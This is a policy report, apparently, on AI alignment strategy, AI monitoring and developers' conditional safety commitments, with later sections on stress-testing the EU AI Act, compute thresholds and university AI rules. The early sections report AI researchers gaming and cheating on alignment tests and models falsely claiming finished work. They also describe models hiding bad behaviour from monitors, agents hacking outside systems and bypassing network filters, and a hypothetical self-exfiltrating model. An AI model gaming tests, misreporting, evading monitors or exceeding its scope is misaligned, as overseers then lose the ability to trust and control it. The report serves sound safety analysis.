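The overall result was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 per cent of three gaps would have an average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The leading method beat the original model for all ten failures on a further test that the AI researchers had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the AI researchers had only one test to optimise for, their improvements did not generalise, so this approach depends on people building several good tests of each failure.

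Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven of the failures the humans covered, and the AI researchers took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the AI side, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored methods. In a fairer comparison, 30 further AI runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human.

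In an early experiment closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The retrained model came close to the released version's alignment scores on the ten failures, but this provides little evidence about unmeasured failures.

These results are good evidence for the "robust" mark where timelines are short and alignment is tractable. They provide almost no evidence about hard alignment, because the experiment included only failures that people already knew how to score. Even with these failures, Chen and colleagues found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 per cent), which they excluded. In some of those runs the AI researchers resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, in some they built training data to imitate the tests, and in others they hid a step that broke the rules.

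### Research that nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment could fail even if the AI researchers are not scheming. Some of the most important tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly. One such task is deciding what good behaviour in a test implies about a more capable system in real use. An AI trained on flawed human judgements will learn to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

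Another such task is combining evidence. Suppose a company has three tests for scheming, and each misses a scheming model 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each test's misses come from a flaw that all three share, they all miss it about 5 per cent of the time, 50 times as often. AI researchers with the same training could easily build the same flaw into many tests, and every individual result might still be correct.

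Human researchers make mistakes too, and usually correct them through further experiments. But if a company wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe, it may release the system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures to show that models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch most such errors today. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become harder but do not estimate how often an undetected error would ruin a safety assessment.

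Their argument changes what the field should work on first. They see two main ways to make AI systems reliable on tasks that people judge badly. Researchers could train them on easier tasks and predict how the training carries over, or they could develop better oversight. Both are open problems. If alignment is hard, automated research can't replace scalable oversight, because nobody could trust its results until oversight worked.

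Theory might gain more from automation than the grid suggests. Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result as a task with clear standards, so AI systems could produce proofs quickly without people having to trust the systems. Someone would still have to judge whether a theorem about idealised learners applies to a real model, and people get that kind of judgement wrong.

### Whether models' reasoning stays readable

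Hobbhahn's first line of defence is to read what models write while they work through a problem. For this to help, the text must be understandable and reflect the real reasons for a model's actions. He would keep reasoning readable even if this reduced performance, perhaps by up to a factor of two.

Greenblatt and Larsen, by contrast, assume in their main case that models already reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, by the time AI is speeding up safety research. They also assume that a decoder for these signals gives only slightly useful results. The other plan, from 18 months earlier, relied on readable reasoning as its main line of defence. A company whose safety plan depends on readable reasoning needs a signpost that shows when this defence is failing.

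Researchers can test for this by comparing how well a model does with and without written reasoning. They can also alter a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the model can solve dangerous problems without written reasoning, or gives the same answer however the reasoning is altered, monitoring that reasoning will miss too much.

Developers can also break the assumption themselves by using a monitor's verdicts to train a model. Shah and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why it helps to check more than a model's own account. Their monitors compared each AI researcher's code with its written description of the method and rejected the method if the two differed materially.

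### What to do if alignment is hard and time is short

No agenda passes in the short, hard scenario, and people disagree about how to respond. Hobbhahn and the roadmap both favor preparing technical work anyway. If the first AI systems that do research are honest and good at difficult conceptual work, they might make progress that humans could not. The roadmap also considers simulating human brains so that people could think at the speed of AI systems. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that developing such simulations would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, which is too long for this scenario.

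Kokotajlo would rather avoid the combination of short timelines and hard alignment. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he presents Plan A partly as a way to gain time to solve alignment. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Barnett and Scher favour a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt" in their report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A company could also stop on its own, let its rivals overtake it, and then offer them whatever its safety researchers found, but the roadmap's writers think few chief executives would agree to that.

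The value of extra time depends on how much it raises the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 20 per cent chance of aligning its AI with six months of work and a 70 per cent chance with ten years. A treaty that provides ten years would then be very valuable. If the chances are 2 and 4 per cent, a ten-year delay would probably only postpone the disaster, and a halt with no end date makes more sense. One participant in the debate over Plan A said that a survey of leading thinkers on this question was in progress. The survey should collect separate estimates for tractable and hard alignment, because averaging the two would hide the disagreement.

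Others would ignore at least part of this scenario. One commenter on Hobbhahn's plan argued that planners should mostly ignore futures in which timelines are short and almost anyone can train a superintelligence, because AI governance would be more or less useless in them. Another replied that he was about 80 per cent confident that we live in such a world, and did not want to give up on 80 per cent of cases. The second commenter has the better argument, because a planner can ignore a likely future only if nothing anyone does would improve it, and the failure of four research agendas does not show that.

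Researchers can still help in the short, hard scenario by gathering evidence of danger rather than trying to build a safe system. Anthropic said in 2023 that its role in a pessimistic case would be to show that safety techniques could not prevent disaster, and to raise the alarm. If an interpretability team found clear signs of scheming in a leading model, and repeated the finding in a way outsiders could check, it would give governments a reason to slow down even if it did not know how to fix the model. It could do this in months. The team would have to keep good records from the start, because without them hostile companies and foreign governments will suspect that the evidence is staged.

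## Testing AI developers' conditional safety commitments

A conditional commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated step, such as adding safeguards or pausing, if a stated condition arises, such as clear signs of scheming in its own model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such promises in their safety policies. These promises are easy to keep while models are harmless, so the useful test is whether a company would still have to keep them when doing so became difficult.

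A tester first identifies five things in the text of a commitment: the condition, who decides whether it has arisen, the action, the deadline and the exceptions. The table lists these for three commitments. The alert rule comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post about how the company now monitors its own research. The Critical rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety policy. The lead rule is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

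| | OpenAI's alert rule | OpenAI's Critical rule for hacking | Anthropic's lead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and "clear evidence" that no rival soon will |
| Who decides | Safety, security and research teams on call | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
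| Action | Pause the activity | "Halt further development" | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| Deadline | 30 minutes | None | None |
| Exceptions | The teams show that it was a false alarm | The halt ends once OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

The alert rule is the best drafted. An agent could do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, but anyone with the logs could check whether the teams had kept to the rule.

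Anthropic's condition is much harder to check. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. The July revision added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

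Mengesha describes Google DeepMind's policy as working similarly, with alerts at what the company calls Critical Capability Levels. The scenarios below test Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, which readers can compare with what the two companies did in 2026.

### Five adverse scenarios

"Clear" means the text settles what the company may or must do. "Partial" means the text requires some step but leaves open whether the company must stop.

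| Scenario | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases first without safeguards | **Partial.** No duty to delay, but the board must approve going ahead if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | **Clear.** It may lower its safeguards if it announces this, adds no meaningful risk and stays "more protective than the other AI developer" |
| Tests can't rule out a dangerous ability | **Partial.** Explain the risk in a published report | **Partial.** Start work on safeguards if the model "appears likely to cross" the threshold |
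| Harm arises in internal use | **Partial.** Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses much greater risks | **Partial.** Dangerous models need safeguards inside the company, but there is no set step once harm has happened |
| Safeguards fail after release | **Partial.** Report changes, usually in the next Risk Report | **Partial.** "Review the sufficiency of our safeguards" |
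| Revenue or a government presses for release | **No answer** | **No answer** |

Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if every rival with a comparable model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic falls short of them. It does not promise to delay if it is level with a careless rival, which is the race that worries people most. The second promise also lapses if even one of those rivals is careless. If there were five such rivals and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only about 33 per cent.

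OpenAI's rival clause sets a minimum standard, which is that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival. If protection could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 80 and a careless rival 10, OpenAI could drop to 11 if it judged that this added no meaningful risk. That judgement is easiest to make when the rival has already made the world more dangerous.

Neither policy has a default for inconclusive tests, which are becoming normal. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Developers could treat other duties the same way,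 so that the less burdensome ones apply whenever it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's analysis of a model used internally is due 30 days after the company decides that the model is much riskier than those it has already reported on. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company reached that conclusion on 1 June, the analysis would be due on 1 July, after four months of use. The policy does not require staff to stop using the model during that time.

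After a release, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, but a working jailbreak can spread in a day. OpenAI has no deadline for its review, and neither company promises to withdraw a model. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also lowered the priority of safety drills in favor of having people continuously attack its safeguards. Such attacks find weak safeguards, but a drill would also show whether managers can agree to switch off a profitable product.

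When a company is under commercial or government pressure to release, the only protection is the choice of who decides. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the main say. OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group and can decide without it, because it may not "filibuster". The board can reverse their decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes the report. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, but a rushed release might not be a breach if the chief executive had properly approved it.

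### What the companies did in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0 on 24 February, though no written commitment required the change. It now recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry but will not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. In April, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

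In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Its policy did not require these pauses, since outside the competitor scenarios Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

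**OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.** Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI suspended research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its framework required a review of the safeguards but not a pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the weak point was internal use, and neither company's policy sets out what to do after internal use causes harm.

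On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards once the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and a full halt once the model reaches it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is therefore only partly right that the framework required the slowdown.

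OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, after it had judged the safeguards good enough for release and four days after it had restarted its largest postponed training run. The formal finding therefore came too late for the halt to make a difference. Three weeks is a reasonable time to investigate such a serious question, but a company could use the same gap to avoid a halt indefinitely. A stronger rule would treat a model as Critical until tests show otherwise.

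It is also hard to say whether Astra's release met the standard. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but attaches no number to this. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that, without a stated level of assurance, the document was not much of a commitment. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. Other safeguards may catch the remaining 8.5 per cent, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether the overall level of protection is acceptable.

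OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it was still planning the update. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said paused work would wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. This is a clear condition for restarting, though OpenAI decides when the condition has been met.

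**The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI stopped most work with its most capable models again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) traced the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training. The Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The framework arguably required OpenAI to stop work with models at the Critical level, because those models need adequate safeguards during development. The pause covered more than the framework required, including evaluations and other uses of tools.

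Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. If it was at least as good at hacking as Astra, the framework barred its release until safeguards against unauthorised actions were good enough. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a commitment working as written. But the framework accepts strong monitoring as an alternative to good alignment, so OpenAI could have argued for release.

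In late October, NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reported an update to OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec describes how models should behave but does not specify when the company must stop.

Both companies paused work in 2026 when their policies did not clearly require it. This is some evidence of good faith, but the pauses followed embarrassing incidents and most lasted weeks. They are weak evidence about whether either company would stop for a year with a careless rival close behind.

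### Planning for failed prevention

The Hugging Face attack supports Mengesha's complaint that developers' policies neglect how organisations would coordinate once prevention had failed. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and the victim disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was the company best placed to explain the attack, but according to its technical report on the incident, it did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

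Some incidents would also fall between the policies' categories. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Developers, cloud companies and officials could each wait for another to act, because nobody knows whose threshold the model has crossed.

He proposes a public Scenario Response Registry, for which an independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. Each organisation would state in its filing what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. In the escaped-model scenario, a cloud company might promise to suspend suspicious accounts within an hour of a developer's warning, but the developer's plan might allow a day to pass before it warns anyone. The registry's staff would compare the filings, point out gaps like this one and hold regular exercises, while keeping sensitive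 details from the public.

The proposal has to overcome several incentive problems, most of which Mengesha concedes:

- Safety benefits everyone, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby pays for it.
- Vague plans preserve bargaining power with regulators and rivals.
- False alarms damage a company's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.
- Organisations may file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.
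- Companies may try to narrow the list of scenarios, while officials may try to expand it to gain power.

Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But a bond gives them another reason to choose a trigger that will never be met, so the registry would have to refuse vague triggers, or set some itself, before accepting a bond.

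He argues that a partial registry is worth having because willing participants would at least know what to expect from one another. This seems right for the cloud company's one-hour promise, which is useful even if no rival files anything. The argument is less convincing for promises to pause, since a company that fears being overtaken needs to know what rivals outside the registry would do.

### Adaptation or failure

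Companies have good reasons to revise safety promises. Anthropic admitted that it finished one set of evaluations under its first policy three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that frequent deadlines led to rushed and less thorough tests. That is a plausible lesson from experience, though the longer interval also made the rule easier to keep.

Removing the pause promise is harder to defend as learning. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on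 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that from the start.

The critics are right about the old promise. Competition was an obvious possibility in 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable when competition makes pausing difficult. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already allowed for lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without such safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used that exception if necessary, but it withdrew the promise because such competition looked likely. The promise therefore failed in the scenario where it was most needed.

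If pausing alone would make the world less safe, Anthropic would do harm by keeping its promise to pause. The effect of a pause depends on how much safety research the company would do with its lead, and on whether pausing would persuade rivals or governments to act. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of either. The revised policy is probably a more accurate guide to what the company will do, which is useful to legislators who might otherwise have relied on the old one.

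A revision is more plausibly adaptation if the company wrote down beforehand what evidence would justify it, and if the replacement still protects people in the scenario that prompted the change. Anthropic's replacement does poorly on the second point because, if a rival is careless, it offers reports and board approval instead of the earlier pause. OpenAI at least announced in 2025 that it expected to revise its rules before a model reached the Critical level. Its new framework should be tested against the same five scenarios as the old one, beginning with a check that it still includes "halt further development".

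## Testing AI rules against developments their drafters did not foresee

A company can rewrite its safety policy in weeks, but a law may stay in force for decades while the technology it covers changes. Laws on technology age quickly because legislators usually regulate a proxy rather than the danger itself. A proxy is something that usually accompanies the danger and is easier to define or measure. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. People can drive dangerously below it and safely above it, but police can enforce a number far more easily than an order to drive safely.

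The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule whose proxy fails to serve its purpose. Such a rule can be underinclusive, missing conduct it should cover, or overinclusive, covering conduct that does no harm. The computation threshold in the imaginary AI law could have both faults at once. It would be underinclusive if small training runs could produce dangerous models, and overinclusive if most large runs produced harmless ones.

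### Supercomputers and clusters

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to keep hostile countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. According to the institute's article *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the government used theoretical speed as its proxy, and in 1991 it counted any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as a supercomputer. Foreign manufacturers were soon selling ordinary computers that fast, so the limit hurt American companies while doing little to restrict access to such machines. From 1991 to 2000 the limit doubled about once a year on average. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000.

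In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit could not solve this problem, because a buyer could import 50 machines rated at 2,000 MTOPS, each well below the 1996 limit, and link them for a theoretical total of 100,000 MTOPS. The government still kept MTOPS as its measure until 2006. By the institute's count, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

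Anyone testing a threshold should check both whether the number is still right and whether the measure still tracks the danger. Officials who check only the number can keep updating a rule for years after it has stopped working.

### How the EU AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it used intended purpose as its main proxy for risk. For example, strict duties would apply to software that screens job applicants but not to a spam filter (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The duties fell mainly on the "provider" who put the system on the market, even if someone else had built it. The proposal's recitals (its explanatory preamble) mention suppliers of pre-trained models only among the third parties who should cooperate "as appropriate" (EU Monitor, *Considerations on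 COM(2021)206*).

A tester in 2021 could have found a gap in the EU's proposed AI Act without predicting ChatGPT, by imagining a small firm that adapts another company's language model to decide which emergency calls get an ambulance first. The proposal treated this use as high-risk and required the training data to be representative and free of errors. But only the model's developer would have seen the data, and the proposal gave it no clear duty to share them. The small firm could not comply, and the developer would not have to fix the model, although it could.

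Several people noticed that the proposed EU AI Act did not deal clearly with general-purpose systems. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, named OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero as examples of increasingly general systems. They said it was unclear whether the original developer or the company adapting the system had to meet the requirements, and urged the Commission to deal with this "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave a similar warning in its submission to the same consultation, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). It returned to general-purpose systems in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) and *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022).

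| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes rules organised by use |
| August 2021 | Clarke and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute warn about general-purpose systems |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council of member states, suggests treating them separately |
| 2022 | France, chairing the Council, proposes separate rules for them |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT; member states agree on some duties for providers of general-purpose systems |
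| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds tiered rules for the underlying models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final structure |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| July 2026 | An amending law postpones the high-risk duties |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose duties begin |

Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must give the companies that build on it the information they need, which would help the ambulance firm. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them from attack.

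Uuk argues that the gap was known before ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore. He works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in this account, but the submission by Clarke and colleagues supports it. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports another letter, sent in October, just before ChatGPT's release. In it, ten civil society groups asked for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems, arguing that these developers were a handful of very well-resourced companies.

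The warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. Clarke and colleagues did not predict a popular chatbot or give a date, and MuZero, a game-playing system, mattered much less to legislators than GPT-3's successors. Drafters receive many warnings, and some never come true. A stress test could have helped by turning Clarke and colleagues' warning into a specific case in which a firm could not obey the law.

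The Commission's power to update the Act would not have closed the gap. Under the proposal, the Commission could add high-risk uses only within eight listed areas, and only if they were at least as risky as those already on the list. Adding more uses would still not have covered a model that was not designed for a particular use.

### The delay of the high-risk duties

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date when the EU AI Act's duties on listed high-risk uses would start to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even the earlier of the new dates is 16 months later than planned and more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

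Tests of a law should include scenarios in which it is delayed, because even a well-drafted duty protects nobody until it applies. The proposal gave technical standards a key role in showing companies how to comply, and it let the Commission write common specifications where standards were missing or inadequate, so the drafters had considered missing standards. In a harder scenario, neither the standards nor the specifications would have been ready when the duties were due to start. The drafters would then have had to choose between enforcing vague duties and leaving people unprotected, and could have prepared simpler interim duties.

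Delaying AI rules also gives the technology more time to diverge from what the rules assume. Rules for high-risk uses that legislators wrote for people using AI as a tool may not take effect until AI agents are doing much of the work.

### What the computation thresholds were meant to catch

To identify the most capable general-purpose models, the final AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

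*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) traces both thresholds to scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more computation perform predictably better. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the European threshold, and no known model exceeded the American one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) recommends treating such a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Catching harmless models is acceptable because further testing will clear them, but the filter must not miss dangerous ones, because nobody will look at them again.

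Two methods let developers build capable models with less training computation, so the filter misses more of them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate can cut the training computation needed by a factor of up to ten. In the second method, a finished model computes for longer on each problem. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at this stage can usually replace about 99 per cent of the training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, might then perform like one trained with ten times the threshold. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. Developers might use either method deliberately to stay below a threshold, but both methods weaken the threshold even when developers use them for other reasons.

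Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase another. If the Commission lowered it to catch small models that run for a long time, it would also catch many harmless ones. If it raised the threshold to spare small firms, it would miss more of the dangerous models. Both errors grow as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the cost of training a simple image classifier to a fixed standard fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The measure is beginning to fail as MTOPS did, but because of long running times rather than clusters.

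Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training computation does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere is an AI developer and would benefit from a looser rule, but its objection is sound if regulators use the threshold to decide which models are dangerous. The objection is much weaker if they use it only to decide which models to examine first. The European Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, though someone has to notice the model first.

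### Developments foreseen and left out

Distillation was already familiar when officials wrote these thresholds, since researchers at Google had published the best-known method in 2015. Villalobos co-wrote a July 2023 study of the trade-off between training and running time, before either government had settled its text. Nobody knew then how far commercial developers would take that trade-off, but officials could still have tested the thresholds against it, because a stress test needs only a plausible scenario.

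| Rule | Development | Described in time? | What the drafters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer limit | Clusters | Unclear in 1991; yes by 2000 | Raised the limit and kept the measure |
| AI Act proposal | General-purpose models | Not settled for April 2021; yes before the final text | Left them out, then added duties |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Missing standards | Yes, in the proposal | Allowed substitute specifications |
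| AI Act's computation threshold | Better algorithms and hardware | Yes, in the Act | Let the Commission change the number |
| EU and US computation thresholds | Distillation | Yes | Left it unclear how to count it |
| EU and US computation thresholds | Longer running time | Yes | Did not count it |

Of these developments, only clusters, as seen from 1991, could reasonably be called unforeseeable. In the AI cases, people had described the development before the text was final, although its timing and size were uncertain. Better forecasting would therefore have improved these rules less than requiring drafters to answer the warnings they already had. For each serious warning in a consultation, drafters could write a short scenario, test the draft against it, and either change the text or publish their reason for not changing it. Some omissions would remain. For example, a legislature might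 sensibly leave out running time if regulators cannot measure it reliably, but the public would know that the legislature had deliberately accepted the risk.

### Testing universities' rules as AI becomes more autonomous

The tests above have the advantage of hindsight. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) tested current rules against AI that acts with less and less human control. The study uses 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia, on AI and on subjects such as privacy, appeals and research ethics. Poudyal froze the collection, the scenarios and the scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before judging any case.

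The 15 scenarios cover five areas at three levels. At the first level, AI assists a person. At the second, it carries out a delegated task, and at the third, it acts with standing authority and little supervision. Testing five universities in each scenario gives 75 cases. The table shows how many of the five universities had a usable answer.

| Area | AI assists | A person delegates to AI | AI acts autonomously |
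|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Drafting help: 2 | Producing an assignment: 4 | Completing a semester's work: 0 |
| Representation | Private help with lectures: 0 | Attending in a student's place: 0 | Representing a student in an appeal: 0 |
| Group work | Helping a group: 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Research | Summarising literature: 5 | Producing synthetic evidence: 0 | Autonomous research: 0 |
| Memory and access | Memory within one course: 5 | A profile across courses: 0 | An agent across university systems: 0 |
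| **All areas, out of 25** | **16** | **4** | **0** |

(The 2 for drafting help is what remains after subtracting the other areas from the published total.)

Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six questions: whether the documents recognise the situation, give someone authority to decide, are consistent with one another, set out a procedure, protect the people affected, and provide for revision. A high score on one question could not make up for a failure on another. A case counted as resolved if specific rules gave a complete answer. It counted as structured discretion if a named person could decide by stated criteria, through a clear procedure and with a right of review. Six cases were resolved, 14 fell under structured discretion, and 55 were indeterminate.

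The universities' documents never directly contradicted one another, and every case had somebody nominally responsible. But in 50 of the 55 indeterminate cases, the documents gave that person or committee too little guidance on how to decide. The AI Act proposal had the same weakness when it required suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate". Adding another statement of principles would not fix this weakness in the universities' documents or the proposal.

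Poudyal alone wrote the scenarios, assigned all 450 scores and audited the results. Fixing the rules beforehand prevented changing the standard to suit the results, but another reader could still score the same document differently. In 30 cases, inadequate authority was the only strict failure. If a second coder had found the authority adequate in all 30, the number of indeterminate cases could have fallen as low as 25. The study also covers only public documents, so a university with good internal procedures may look unprepared.

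The fall from 16 to 4 to none fits what happened to the AI Act, but five universities in one state are too few to show how common the pattern is. Legislators could easily use the same method. They would keep a bill's text fixed, imagine the AI system becoming more independent one step at a time, and record the point at which the bill's rules no longer specify what anyone must do.

### The price of keeping a rule current

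Each common remedy for an ageing rule makes it harder for companies to know what the law will require of them.

| Remedy | What it handles best | Cost in legal certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Broad standards | New kinds of system | Companies may have to wait for courts to say what the words mean |
| Delegated updating | A number or list that is out of date | The rule may change while a model is in development |
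| Review dates | Slow drift | Companies can't plan far beyond the next review |
| Several proxies | The failure of one measure | Companies must interpret more tests, which may disagree |

Broad standards can last a long time. The Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade, is still the basis of American antitrust law. But the meaning of a broad standard can be unclear. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization", and until courts narrowed its meaning, prosecutors used it against people who had broken a website's terms of service. Similarly, Recital 97 of the European Union's final AI Act says that legal certainty requires a clear definition of general-purpose models, but then relies on "significant generality", which companies could read in several ways. An easier measure is to keep a precise rule and state its purpose in the text,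 so that courts can interpret the rule in light of that purpose. The Institute for Law & AI recommends this but concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether it works.

**Delegated updating** lets a regulator change details without a new law. In a commentary on AI policy, the Institute for Law & AI calls updating "perhaps the most important element". Updates can take effect quickly. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips and put the new rule into effect within a week of announcing it, though this came a year after the original rule. The regulator also needs broad enough powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators as well as change the computation threshold, so it could respond if computation stopped being a useful measure. After such a change, a developer that began training under the old rule might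 face new duties at release. The Commission could exempt training runs already under way, but the new duties would then not cover those models.

**Review dates** create less uncertainty because companies know when a change may come. Clarke and colleagues asked for a timetable of revisions because regulators have found it hard to update rules quickly enough. However, agencies often treat reviews as paperwork, and a three-year cycle could miss a whole generation of AI systems.

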